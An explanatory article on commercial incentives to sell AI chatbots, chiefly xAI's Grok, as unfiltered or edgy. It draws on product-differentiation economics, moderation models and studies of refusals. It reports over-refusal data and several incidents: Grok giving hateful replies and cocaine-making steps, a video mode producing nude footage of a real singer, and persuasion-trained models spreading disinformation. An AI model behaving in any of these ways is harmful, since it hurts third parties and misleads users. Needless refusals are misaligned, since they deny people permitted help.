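# Commercial incentives to market AI models as edgy, unfiltered or politically contrarian

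## What does it mean to sell an AI model as "unfiltered"?

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT answer questions, write text and make pictures on request, and the large companies that sell them restrict what they will produce. These restrictions are generally called safeguards, and they include everything a developer does to keep a model (the trained software behind the chatbot) from producing certain outputs, whether by training, instructions, filters or account rules. Users mostly notice refusals, when a model declines to do what they ask. Some refusals prevent harm, but others are over-refusals, where a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Grok*, Glover's profile of one of ChatGPT's rivals, reports that Sharon Gai, an author and speaker on AI, asked ChatGPT to summarise a text involving suicide and was refused outright.

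"Unfiltered" is a marketing term for a model with fewer of these restrictions. Like "uncensored", "edgy" and "spicy", it has no technical definition. A buyer might take any of these words to mean that the model will produce swearing, pornography, unfashionable political views or bomb-making instructions, and sellers have little reason to clarify.

The first prominent case came on 3 November 2023, when xAI, which Elon Musk had founded that year, introduced its chatbot Grok. In *Announcing Grok* (2023), xAI promised that Grok would "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems", said it "has a rebellious streak", and told people who hate humour not to use it. This is product differentiation, which means making a product different from its rivals in quality or character so that it need not compete on price alone. xAI had a clear reason to choose character, because by its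 own figures Grok's first model trailed OpenAI's GPT-4 on every test in the announcement. On a broad multiple-choice exam, for instance, it scored 73% against GPT-4's 86.4%. A latecomer could offer humour and a willingness to answer more questions immediately. The Conversation judged that the "spicy" promise helped Grok go viral.

Wired's *Elon Musk Announces Grok, a ‘Rebellious’ AI With Few Guardrails* (2023) noted that xAI had not explained what it meant by "spicy" or "rebellious". The announcement also contained limits, which got much less attention. xAI wanted to empower users "subject to the law" and promised to develop "reliable safeguards against catastrophic forms of malicious use", so even at launch it was not offering a model that would do anything.

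xAI merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in February 2026. It took the name SpaceXAI that July, as Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported, and by late October it was calling itself SpaceXSI.

### Where a model's manner and limits come from

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. At that point it has no consistent manner and no reliable habit of refusing. Both come mostly from post-training, the later stage in which the model learns how to behave towards users. People or other models rate its replies, and the developer adjusts it towards the replies that score well, so it becomes more cautious or more cheeky depending on which the raters reward. This is a slower way to change a model's behaviour because it requires more training and testing.

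A company can quickly change how a model behaves by rewriting its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message. The rewrite can take minutes and applies from the next conversation. According to PolitiFact, xAI did this over the 4 July weekend of 2025. Musk had complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and xAI added an instruction that it should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as the claims were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was producing hateful replies.

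Outsiders can rarely read these instructions. xAI began publishing Grok's in May 2025, after what it called an "unauthorized" change made Grok talk about "white genocide" unprompted. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* named xAI and Anthropic as two of the few major AI companies that publish their instructions. When xAI explained Grok's antisemitic replies in July, it blamed a line telling Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", but the programmer Simon Willison could not find that line anywhere in the published history. He attributed this to xAI updating the public copy by hand.

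Filters are programs, separate from the model, that check users' messages and the model's replies or pictures, and block content the company has chosen to block. A developer can tighten or relax a filter without changing the model. Modes are settings, sold or given to users, that change a model's manner or limits, often by replacing its instructions. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X*, a review by an American non-profit that rates technology for families, lists conspiracy, unhinged, argumentative, romantic, sexy and therapist modes, along with a voice mode for children.

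Who can use each of these depends on age checks. Common Sense Media (2026) found in January that Grok's website did not check ages and that the mobile app only asked users how old they were, so a teenager could easily reach companions meant for erotic roleplay. xAI has since changed its *Terms of Service* slightly. An earlier version urged parents to monitor their teenagers carefully. The version of 27 October 2026 keeps the minimum age of 13 but adds that the company applies "controls and safeguards designed to support age appropriate experiences" as the law requires.

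Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), models should obey users and developers except in specific categories that call for a refusal or a "safe completion", roughly an answer that helps as far as it safely can. OpenAI also sets defaults that users or developers may override, alongside fixed rules that they may not. A company can therefore let them make a model rude, for example, while still barring instructions for violence for everyone. The reasons behind the rules are partly commercial. When OpenAI explained the document in March 2026, it gave its goals as empowering users, preventing serious harm and keeping its own "license to operate".

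SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) reserves the company's right to modify, suspend or discontinue the service for business reasons, or for no reason where the law permits. Someone who subscribes to get an unrestricted mode could therefore lose it a week later.

### Four kinds of loosening

"Unfiltered" runs together at least four changes, and a company can make any one of them without the others.

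In its mildest sense, "unfiltered" describes a model's **tone**. TechCrunch's *Grok may soon get an ‘Unhinged Mode’* (January 2025) reported that a page on xAI's website described a coming mode whose answers would be "objectionable, inappropriate, and offensive", in the manner of "an amateur stand-up comic who is still learning the craft". A user who turns this mode on chooses a more offensive tone, but the information in the answers need not change.

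**Sexual content** is different because it can depict real people. xAI's image and video generator, Grok Imagine, has a "Spicy" mode. In BetaNews' *Grok Imagine launches Spicy Mode, for 'edgier, more visually daring' creations*, a spokesperson pitched it at "creators exploring edgier, more visually daring narratives". Written erotica about invented characters and a nude video of a real woman are both sexual content, but only the video has a victim. A permissive company still has to tell such cases apart millions of times. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, told Business Insider (2025) that a company without a hard line has more grey areas to police.

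**Political slant** is a consistent lean in a model's answers towards one side, either measured or perceived by users. The July 2025 instruction is an example of a company trying to shift it. Such a shift changes which claims the model presents as true or which sources it relies on, but the model may still refuse as often as before and use no coarser language.

**Help with dangerous tasks** is the kind that worries safety researchers most, since it can harm people who never used the product. Soon after Grok's launch, Musk shared a screenshot in which it gave step-by-step directions for making cocaine, "for educational purposes", ending with the hope that the cook would not blow himself up or get arrested. Musk remarked that the information was already on the web. That is a fair defence of this one answer, but it would be a poor one for a model that could fill in steps a search engine cannot.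 The kinds also blur easily in advertising. Musk's screenshot contained both a joke and a missing refusal, and a viewer could not tell which one he was promoting.

### The claim and the behaviour

An advertisement is good evidence of what a company thinks buyers want, but weak evidence of what the model does. A model can be more or less filtered than its advertising suggests.

AI models sold as unfiltered are sometimes tamer than their marketing suggests. TechCrunch looked for Grok's Unhinged Mode in January 2025, nine months after Musk first teased it, and could not find it. Despite its "anti-woke" reputation, Grok also gave progressive answers to some political questions when paying subscribers first got access in December 2023.

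In other cases the product goes further than the company admits. BetaNews wrote that Spicy Mode had filters to prevent nudity. RAINN's *Grok’s ‘Spicy’ AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*, a statement by an American organisation against sexual violence, quotes Jess Weatherbed, a journalist at The Verge, who got topless videos of a famous singer on her first try without asking for nudity. One tester's experience cannot show how often this happened, but it does show that the filters did not reliably prevent nudity. A "safe" label deserves as much suspicion as an "unhinged" one, since Common Sense Media's testers still got sexually violent language and detailed explanations of dangerous ideas with Grok's "Kids Mode" switched on.

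The description also changes with the audience. xAI advertised rebellion and creative freedom to the public. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus for its 2026 share sale, told investors about modes with "more candid, direct, or less reserved or irreverent outputs" that give users "greater flexibility and control". It also warned that these modes carried heightened risks, including explicit content, nonconsensual imagery and harassment. Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s Problem Now* said more bluntly that Spicy lets users make pornographic or otherwise "not safe for work" images and videos, and that Unhinged is a combative personality. The prospectus is probably the most careful of these descriptions, since securities law punishes companies that mislead investors about risk, but it gives no refusal rates for Grok. Measuring those requires putting the same requests to several models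 and counting the refusals.

### Who sells such models, and who pays

Five kinds of seller make some version of the promise.

| Kind of seller | What it offers | Loosening most in view |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer with an edgy brand | Its own general-purpose model, with irreverence as part of the brand (Grok) | Tone, with some of the other three |
| Firm selling altered open-weight models | A model that anyone can download and run, changed so that it rarely refuses | Dangerous tasks and sexual content |
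| Companion chatbot company | A friend, partner or character to talk to | Sexual content |
| Politically branded chatbot | Answers that suit one political side | Slant |
| Mainstream developer that relaxes some rules | A general product with particular limits lifted (OpenAI announced an "adult mode", then shelved it) | Sexual content and over-refusal |

A product can fit more than one row. Grok belongs in the first row, but it also has companion characters, some of them explicitly for romantic or sexual interaction. Musk has also presented it as a corrective to ChatGPT's politics, and xAI has released the parameters of Grok's first two generations for anyone to download and alter.

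Companies that sell "unfiltered" models earn money in much the same ways as other AI companies. The most direct is subscriptions, where the person who wants the rude or sexual output also pays for it. Grok began as an extra for people who paid $16 a month for the top tier of X, Musk's social network. Fortune's *xAI’s ‘rebellious’ Grok chatbot may amuse Elon Musk and his fans* noted that this undercut ChatGPT's $20 plan but doubted that Grok would do much for X's subscriptions. By the end of March 2026, SpaceX counted about 6.3 million paying subscribers, of whom 1.9 million paid for Grok plans and the rest for X plans.

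A company that relies on advertising sells its users' time to advertisers, who may not want their names next to the content that held the users' interest. Attention economics studies markets like this, in which firms compete for people's time and notice. SpaceX makes a good deal of its AI income from advertising because its AI division includes X, and it lists "advertiser backlash" among the risks of its looser modes. In 2025 the division took in $3.2 billion from advertising, subscriptions, data licensing and sales to developers, and ran an operating loss of $6.4 billion. It is hard to judge the worth of an edgy chatbot from either figure, since by the company's own account substantially all of the division's revenue in 2023 and 2024 came from X.

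Developers buy access to a model through an API, a connection that lets their software send requests to the model for a fee. They then write their own instructions and put their own name on the product, so they care less about the model's public persona than about whether the model will do the job.

Business and government contracts have the least to do with Grok's joking manner. When Grok launched, Fortune saw nothing in it for business users. SpaceX now offers business, enterprise and government versions, and in September 2025 the US government's purchasing agency arranged for federal agencies to use Grok for 42 cents each until March 2027. The Department of Defense had signed a $200 million contract with xAI that July, the same month as the "politically incorrect" instruction. It gave similar contracts to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which suggests that it was not paying for Grok's manner.

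## When does it pay a company to loosen its safeguards?

Loosening safeguards pays when the customers it attracts are worth more to the company than what it risks losing in other customers, contracts and fines. Economists have studied choices like this for almost a century, first with shops and later with newspapers and social media. Few have written about chatbots directly, so deciding which of their results apply takes some judgement.

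### Why a weaker product keeps its distance

Hotelling (1929) imagined two merchants selling the same good to customers spread evenly along a line. Each customer buys from whichever merchant is cheaper after adding the cost of the trip. Distance can stand for any quality in which products differ. Hotelling's example was cider. A customer whose cider is sourer than she likes is worse off in much the same way as one who had to walk further. Economists have since used the line to model newspapers' political slant. For chatbots, it could run from a model that refuses at the slightest doubt to one that refuses almost nothing.

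Hotelling concluded that the sellers would crowd together, because a merchant who moves towards his rival keeps the customers behind him, who still have no nearer shop, and wins some of those in between. Buyers therefore face "an excessive sameness", he argued, and the two American parties take nearly identical positions because a radical departure would lose too many votes. By this reasoning, a new chatbot should be much like ChatGPT with one slight improvement. He warned that an exact copy would risk a price war, but thought a small difference was enough to avoid one.

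Fifty years later, *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* (d'Aspremont, Gabszewicz and Thisse, 1979) showed that his conclusion does not follow. For two sellers in symmetrical positions, Hotelling's prices hold only if each stays within a quarter of the street's length of his own end. If they are closer together, either can undercut the other slightly and take the whole market, so prices never settle. The paper then changes one assumption, making the cost of distance rise with its square, which gives stable prices wherever the sellers stand. Now each seller earns more by moving as far from the other as possible. If their positions are symmetrical, their markup over cost is proportional to the gap between them, so it is twice as large at opposite ends of the street as at the quarter points, and zero when they are side by side. They always split the customers evenly in these positions,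 so profits change in the same proportion.

A company can win customers by moving closer to its rivals, but moving away helps protect its price. A free chatbot, like a political party, has no price to protect, so its maker has more reason to stay near the middle. A company that depends on subscriptions has more reason to differ from its rivals.

Neither paper explains why the weaker company should be the one to move, because the sellers in both are equally good. *Targeted product design* (Bar-Isaac, Caruana and Cuñat, 2021) adds differences in quality and cost. In its model, consumers sit around the rim of a circle, and a firm can place its product at the rim or nearer the centre. A product at the rim appeals strongly to the people next to it and puts off everyone else, while one near the centre has mild appeal for everyone. The paper's example is a Persian restaurant choosing between burgers,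 which are near the centre, and a traditional broth of lamb's head and trotters, which is at the rim. Firms with lower quality or higher costs choose the rim, because most consumers would get better value elsewhere and these firms need the few who will pay for exactly what they make. xAI was in roughly this position when it launched Grok.

Johnson and Myatt (2006), in *On the Simple Economics of Advertising, Marketing, and Product Design*, found that in many settings profit is U-shaped in how much buyers disagree about a product's worth. Firms do well with something everybody quite likes or something a few people love, and badly in between. A slightly edgy chatbot might therefore be the worst choice, since it would irritate mainstream users without satisfying people who want few safeguards. However, Bar-Isaac and colleagues found that a compromise can be best when enthusiasts barely notice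 the first steps towards the middle but strongly dislike the later ones. If Grok's fans mainly object to lectures, for example, a model that swears but still refuses to write pornography could keep most of them.

A newcomer can also benefit from looser safeguards without serving a niche. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models an established company and a newcomer that each train a simple statistical model. Each company labels some of its training data for the best performance and some for the safest output, and these goals conflict, so any gain in safety reduces performance. Regulators and the public watch the established company more closely, so it must meet a stricter safety standard. The newcomer can therefore match its performance with a limited amount of data, even if the established company has an unlimited amount. This advantage shrinks as the two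 safety standards converge.

In that model, loosening safeguards makes the product better for everybody. This describes reducing over-refusal reasonably well, but not adding slurs or pornography, which many users would count as a fault. The assumption that newcomers attract less scrutiny fits an unknown start-up much better than it fits xAI, whose founder was one of the most closely watched businessmen in the world.

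### A worked example

In this invented example, 90 million chatbot users want a mainstream model and 10 million want a loose one. A late entrant with a mediocre model could win only 3% of the first group, or 2.7 million people, because better products already serve them. If it loosened its safeguards, it could win 60% of the second group, or 6 million people, because no other company serves them. At $20 per user per year, the mainstream product would bring in $54 million a year and the loose one $120 million. Loosening therefore pays as long as its expected costs are below the $66 million difference.

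Written as a rule, the entrant should loosen if

$20 × (loose users won − mainstream users won) > business contracts lost + expected penalties + extra running costs.

The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by its probability. Fairly small changes to either number can change whether loosening safeguards pays.

| What changes | Mainstream product | Loose product | Better choice |
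|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting case) | $54m | $120m | Loose, by $66m |
| The model improves and could win 7% of mainstream users | $126m | $120m | Mainstream, by $6m |
| A rival also sells a loose model, so the entrant wins only 25% of that group | $54m | $50m | Mainstream, by $4m |
| Business customers worth $70m would buy only the mainstream version | $124m | $120m | Mainstream, by $4m |
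| The loose version carries a 10% chance of a $700m penalty | $54m | $50m | Mainstream, by $4m |

Whether loosening pays depends most on the quality of the entrant's model. It stops paying once the entrant can win only 6.7% of mainstream users. Even if the loose version captured all 10 million people who wanted one, keeping the safeguards would pay better with a mainstream share of just over 11%. A company that markets loose safeguards because its model is behind should therefore lose interest as the model catches up, unless its brand has become hard to change by then.

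The entrant's 60% in the third row is based on having no competitors in that part of the market. That may not last, since a rival can add a permissive setting in weeks. If several companies loosen their safeguards in turn to win the same people, the result is a race, which economists model separately.

Penalties deter some companies much more than others. With a possible fine of $500 million, loosening safeguards stops being profitable once the probability of the fine passes about 13%, assuming the company could pay it. A small firm with only $50 million cannot lose more than that, so even a certain fine would not outweigh the $66 million it gains from loosening. Losing access to an app store is a weaker deterrent than it sounds, at least in this example. If the loss wiped out the year's revenue but brought no fine, the entrant would still loosen its safeguards unless the chance of losing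 access exceeded 55%.

Several modest costs can also add up to outweigh the gain from loosening safeguards. Suppose the entrant could win 5% of mainstream users, stands to lose $20 million in business contracts, and faces a 5% chance of a $300 million penalty. Loosening would still pay if only one of these applied, but all three together leave the entrant $5 million worse off than it would be with the mainstream product.

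In practice a company may not have to choose, because it can sell one model with several modes. If mainstream users did not mind the loose mode, the late entrant could keep both groups and earn $174 million. But the loose mode could drive mainstream users away, and a company with more of them has more to lose. A market leader with 40% of the mainstream group, or 36 million people, would lose money on a loose mode that brought in 6 million new users if more than one in six of its existing users left. The late entrant has only 2.7 million mainstream users to lose.

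The company's costs and revenue would differ for each kind of loosening. A ruder tone is cheap to provide and unlikely to bring a large fine. Sexual content may attract people who will pay more than $20, but it brings legal risk, especially when it shows real people. Help with dangerous tasks probably attracts few paying customers and carries a small chance of an enormous penalty. These calculations include only the company's own costs, so they leave out the harm to a woman whose face appears in a fake nude video unless a court, a regulator or angry customers make the company pay for it.

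### Attention, and what it costs to serve

Companies that earn from attention have a further reason to be provocative. The best evidence comes from social media. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, describes an experiment in which a browser extension randomly hid toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People who were shown less of it spent less time on the platforms, saw fewer adverts and wrote less toxic posts. One of the researchers writes in ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) that 742 people were asked to install the extension, and defines toxic content as rude, disrespectful or hostile. A separate survey experiment gave evidence that toxicity triggers curiosity, which would explain why people keep looking at things they find unpleasant.

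A scandal could also act as free advertising by making people curious. Suppose the entrant in the example normally spends $15 on adverts to attract each new subscriber, and a public row about its chatbot brings in a million subscribers for nothing. If they all subscribed out of curiosity and cancelled after three months, having paid only $5 each, the row would be worth $5 million at most, less than the $15 million the company would normally spend to attract that many. The free publicity is worth most to a company few people have heard of, and much less to one that is already well known.

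A company that trains its model to hold people's attention can also make it more provocative without intending to. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, using feedback from those audiences. The models became more persuasive, but the sales models also began to misdescribe products, the election models used more inflammatory populist language, and the social media models spread disinformation, in one case by inflating the number of deaths in a news story. Because the audiences were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how real people would respond, but it does show that a developer can get these results without asking for them.

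*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In one version of its setup, a user sees how several imperfect AI models will converse with her and then picks the one that should serve her best. Competition can leave her almost as well off as if she had used a model that fully shared her goals, provided the models' biases are varied enough to offset one another. The disagreement with El and Zou is largely about what users know when they choose. Competition rewards usefulness if users know how useful each model will be to them, but it rewards persuasion if they judge by how convincing an answer sounds. Neither result protects third parties, because a model can serve its user by harming someone else, for example by making a fake nude picture of the user's classmate.

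Attention is less valuable to a chatbot company than to a social network, because every answer uses computing power. An extra hour of scrolling costs Facebook little and brings in advertising revenue, whereas an extra hour of chat from a flat-fee subscriber adds computing costs but no revenue.

Suppose each answer costs the entrant a fifth of a cent. An ordinary user who asks for five answers a day costs $3.65 a year, but one who talks to a companion character all evening and gets 100 answers a day costs $73, against the $20 she pays. If a tenth of the loose product's 6 million users use it this heavily and nobody on the mainstream product does, the advantage of loosening falls from $66 million to about $12 million. If the cost of an answer halved, the advantage would be about $39 million. The company could also limit heavy use or charge for it, though that might drive away its keenest customers.

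Erotica would make OpenAI money if it persuaded free users to start paying, but it would increase the company's losses if it mostly made existing users talk for longer. This complicates the common explanation that AI companies are drawn to sexual content because it brings in money quickly. In October 2025, when OpenAI was losing more money than it made, *Dating chatbot expert* (O'Brien, 2025) quoted Zilan Qian of Oxford University's China Policy Lab, who said that erotica would bring the company "quick money". Two months before he announced erotica for adults, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, named a "sexbot avatar" as an example of something that could raise growth or revenue but would conflict with the company's mission.

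### What models of content moderation predict

Social media companies face a similar decision about how much offensive material to remove. Economists have modelled this decision in detail, and their main finding is that it depends on who pays the company.

Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2022), in *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, model a single platform whose users post material that everyone agrees how to rank from 0 (mild) to 1 (extreme). People with more extreme views get more out of posting, and everyone dislikes reading posts more extreme than their own. The platform picks a cut-off and removes everything above it. This drives away extreme users but makes the platform more pleasant for mild ones, so moderation can increase the total number of users. An advertising platform wants as many users as possible, while a subscription platform also has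 to consider how much each will pay.

They found that the advertising platform moderates in more situations, but the subscription platform moderates more strictly when it does moderate. This is because the subscription fee has already put off the mildest users, and those who remain are less easily offended, so the platform often has little to gain from removing anything. If it does decide to attract mild users, it can cut the fee and moderate strictly at the same time, and the two measures reinforce each other.

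Let v be the most a user can gain from reading. When the platforms moderate, the advertising platform sets its cut-off at √(2v) and the subscription platform at √(2v/3). If v is 0.32, the advertising platform keeps everything up to 0.8 on the scale, while the subscription platform keeps only content up to about 0.46. Subscription services should therefore be either the tamest or the most extreme in the market. Liu and colleagues compared this prediction with the written policies of 103 social media platforms. Only two did no moderation, and both relied mainly on subscriptions. Platforms that relied on advertising tended to have less restrictive policies than subscription platforms. This pattern matches the theory, but the evidence that subscription services can be the most extreme comes from only two platforms.

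The prediction that subscription businesses split into very strict and very loose ones is plausible for chatbots, and it agrees with the research on niche products. But the reason for moderating is mostly absent. On a social network, one person's offensive post spoils the experience of others. In a private chat nobody else sees the reply, so a company can give one user obscene replies and another polite ones without bothering either. This model of moderation applies almost unchanged to output that other people see, such as Grok's public replies on X or the pictures its users share there.

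That model treats advertisers as little more than a source of money. *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms* (Madio and Quinn) also models their preferences. In it, a platform funded by advertising hosts some content that is unsafe but not plainly illegal. Removing this content reassures advertisers, who fear for their reputations. But if users enjoy it, removing it also shrinks the audience that advertisers are paying to reach.

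In the simplest version, the platform removes nothing if the damage to an advertiser's reputation (λ) is no greater than users' enjoyment of the unsafe content (φ) multiplied by what an advertiser earns from each user who sees its advert (r). In their charts for users who like such content, Madio and Quinn set φ = 0.05 and r = 0.9, so the platform removes nothing until λ passes 0.045. Above that, it removes part of the unsafe content, or all of it if advertisers stand to lose enough.

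In their model, fiercer competition between platforms also tends to loosen moderation. This happens when users enjoy unsafe content, and even when they mildly dislike it, because cleaner platforms attract more advertisers and users dislike adverts too. If users dislike unsafe content strongly enough, competition makes moderation stricter.

Advertisers have restrained companies in practice. After brands left YouTube over brand safety in 2018, YouTube tightened its rules. According to research that Madio and Quinn cite, video makers responded by putting more of their effort into Patreon, where fans pay them directly. If advertisers make one chatbot company stricter, demand for looser material could likewise move to services that charge for it.

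A chatbot company funded entirely by subscriptions has no advertisers to offend, unlike SpaceX, which sells adverts on X. But firms that process card payments can put similar pressure on smaller companies. O'Brien describes Civitai, a site for AI-generated art that deliberately allowed sexual content from the start because so many people wanted it. In 2025, under pressure from sources including card processors and a new American law, Civitai banned fake images of real people, and engagement dropped. The drop suggests that the banned material had been attracting users, who would not have asked for the ban themselves.

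Business customers create a different incentive. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI developer that sells access to several competing firms. In one example, a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice. This damages the agency's reputation, not the developer's, so the agency will either train the model further itself or pay the developer more for a safer one. Tsoy found that competition between such firms generally makes them invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The developer may invest too little because bargaining over fees leaves it with only part of the benefit its work creates.

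This is the strongest theoretical reason for a company with business customers to keep strict safeguards. But Tsoy assumes that safety work never makes the model less useful, which rules out the trade-off that "unfiltered" sellers exploit, and he leaves out catastrophic harm. The incentive also weakens if a developer can sell a polite version to companies and a rude one to everybody else, unless the companies' own customers associate the two versions.

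### When the damage spreads to other companies

A scandal at one chatbot company can affect its rivals' earnings as well as its own. It may hurt rivals by making people distrust chatbots in general, or help them by prompting the company's customers to switch.

The invented example can illustrate both effects. Suppose the entrant has loosened its model's safeguards and has 6 million of the market's 100 million users. If a scandal makes 2% of all users give up chatbots, the industry loses 2 million users and $40 million a year. The entrant bears about $2.4 million of that, and its rivals bear the rest. If a third of the entrant's users switch to its rivals instead, that is also 2 million people, but the entrant loses the whole $40 million and its rivals gain it. The entrant therefore has a much stronger incentive to be careful in the second case.

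Which effect dominates probably depends on whom people blame. An edgy brand makes it easy to blame the company, because its advertising has set it apart from its competitors. A rival can then present its own refusals as a selling point. People are more likely to blame the technology if they cannot tell the products apart, or if the failure is one that any chatbot might produce, such as instructions for a weapon. New laws also usually spread the burden across the industry, since a legislature that reacts to one company's product tends to write rules for all companies, including the careful ones.

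The established companies therefore gain from a rival with loose safeguards when its embarrassments damage only its own reputation, but lose when the public or a legislature treats those embarrassments as typical of AI. This gives them good reason to emphasise how they differ from it, and some reason to support rules that would bind it, particularly rules they already follow.

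## How many people want a less restricted model, and for what?

The worked example assumed that one chatbot user in ten wants a less restricted model. No usage study gives the real share, which is bound to depend on which restrictions are loosened. Someone who wants a chatbot to play a lover may have no interest in racist jokes, and a biologist with a question about viruses probably wants neither. The best evidence concerns role-play, which companies can count, and refusals, which researchers have tested in experiments. Evidence on tone is much scarcer because usage studies sort conversations by subject, so a rude answer about tax is counted only as a conversation about tax. Demand for partisan answers has to be judged from separate evidence, mostly polls and how well politically branded chatbots have done.

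### Role-play and sexual content

The fullest data on ordinary chatbot users comes from *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, a group of OpenAI staff and academic economists. They used an automated system to classify a representative sample of conversations without any person reading them. By July 2025, around 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT. Games and role-play made up 0.4% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection another 1.9%, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. A broader category in OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, covering personal reflection, exploration and play, came to 11%.

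ChatGPT users send 2.5 billion messages a day, so even 0.4% is 10 million messages. Those could come from 100,000 people sending 100 each or 2 million people sending five each, which would be very different markets for a company selling subscriptions.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports a far higher figure. The study, by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, covers more than 100 trillion tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. OpenRouter passes requests from developers and individual users to hundreds of models. Role-play accounted for about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models handled there. These models carried about a third of OpenRouter's traffic by late 2025, so their role-play alone was roughly a sixth of the total.

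That 52% doesn't measure demand for pornography, because the "Roleplay" label combines adult material with role-playing games and creative dialogue. The researchers also never saw the conversations. OpenRouter ran about 0.25% of prompts through a Google classifier, using at most the first 1,000 characters of each. It sampled only customers who had agreed to share data in return for lower prices.

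Counting tokens also overstates how much of chatbot use consists of long conversations. A chatbot usually rereads the whole conversation before each reply. If every exchange adds 200 tokens, a conversation of 50 exchanges uses about 255,000 tokens, while 50 separate questions of the same length use 10,000. A few people role-playing at length could therefore use more tokens than a much larger number of people asking for recipes. The ChatGPT study avoids this distortion by counting messages.

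Differences in units and labels alone can't explain the gap between 0.4% and 52%. People who find one service too strict go elsewhere, so each service has a self-selected group of users. Suppose 5 in every 100 chatbot users want sexual role-play, and four of them move to a permissive service because the strict one refuses. The strict service is left with one such user among 96, while the permissive one may have few users of any other kind. Neither company could work out the original 5% from its own records. ChatGPT did not offer erotica to adults during the study period, which probably discouraged many people from asking.

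Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, found evidence of this sorting in votes from a website where people compare two models' answers. They estimated how refusals affect which model users prefer and how willing users are to make risky requests at all. Proprietary models gave better answers but refused more, which allowed weaker open-weight models to compete for the risky requests. This is close to what the theory of niche products predicts for a company with a mediocre model. If every model had to follow the same rules, the proprietary ones could gain market share.

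Proprietary models handled about 70% of role-play tokens on OpenRouter in May 2025, but only about 42% later that year. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute the appeal of open-weight models partly to their lighter content filters. But these models are also cheaper and easier to customise, and they improved considerably that year, so it is hard to know how much of the shift was due to refusals.

### How people react to a refusal

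Users dislike refusals when they can compare them with an answer. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, read replies from two models and vote for one or declare a tie. He trained a classifier to separate ethical refusals, such as declining to explain how to hack a computer, from technical ones, such as having no access to live gold prices. He also separated both from disclaimers, where the model adds a warning but attempts the task.

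| Type of reply | Share of all replies | Votes won overall | Votes won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87.2% | 36% | n/a |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 27% |
| Answer with a technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 4% |

As expected, answers beat refusals, but ethical refusals did much worse than technical ones, even though both left the visitor without an answer. Pasch suggests that people hear a moral judgement in an ethical refusal and resent it. If so, part of the demand for "unfiltered" models is a wish not to be lectured, which a company could satisfy by rewording its refusals without changing its rules.

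Ethical refusals won 15% of votes when a moderation tool had flagged the request as illicit, but only 5% when it had flagged violence. They also won 5% on sexual requests, but that figure rests on about two votes out of 42. Visitors apparently accepted a refusal to help with crime more readily than a refusal to write something violent. This is the only direct comparison here between kinds of loosening, and it suggests that most dissatisfied users are not looking for help with dangerous tasks. However, visitors to a model-testing site may not be typical, and some were surely trying to provoke a refusal.

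Voting takes no effort, and a disappointed visitor may keep using the same chatbot. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, looked at what people did next. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse one person's request and answer a nearly identical request from someone else. Kireyev used this as a natural experiment, comparing how often users wrote again after a refusal and after an answer in two large collections of real conversations covering 15 models.

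Kireyev had enough data for precise estimates in 13 cases, each covering one model in one set of conversations. In seven, a refusal lowered the proportion of users who wrote again by 3 to 17 percentage points. In the other six, he found no distinguishable effect. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, while the estimate for GPT-4.1-mini was 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. These models are now old, and writing again is a crude measure of satisfaction, since someone who angrily retries the same request counts as engaged. Kireyev attributes the one case in which refusals seemed to make people write more to such retries. The data also don't show whether anyone left the service for good.

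The wording of a refusal changes how people react to it. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues gave 480 Americans a series of requests, each with an innocent or malicious motive. For example, some participants imagined asking for classic jokes to include in a coffee-table book, while others imagined wanting to turn the jokes against particular groups. Each participant then read and rated a reply, which could be a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, an offer of related help, a vague partial answer or a full answer.

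Participants liked full answers best whatever their motive. Among the alternatives, they preferred a vague partial answer, which gave general information without the details someone would need to act on it. This lowered ratings less than half as much as a flat refusal. The "safe completion" in OpenAI's published rules is similar. However, Zheng and colleagues designed their partial answers to look cooperative and never mention a refusal, so a user might not realise that the model had left something out. The participants were also acting out motives they did not have, so their tolerance for malicious requests may not reflect how they would feel about real ones.

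Pasch likewise found that ethical refusals' share of votes rose by 9 percentage points for each standard deviation of extra length. Longer refusals often give reasons or suggest alternatives.

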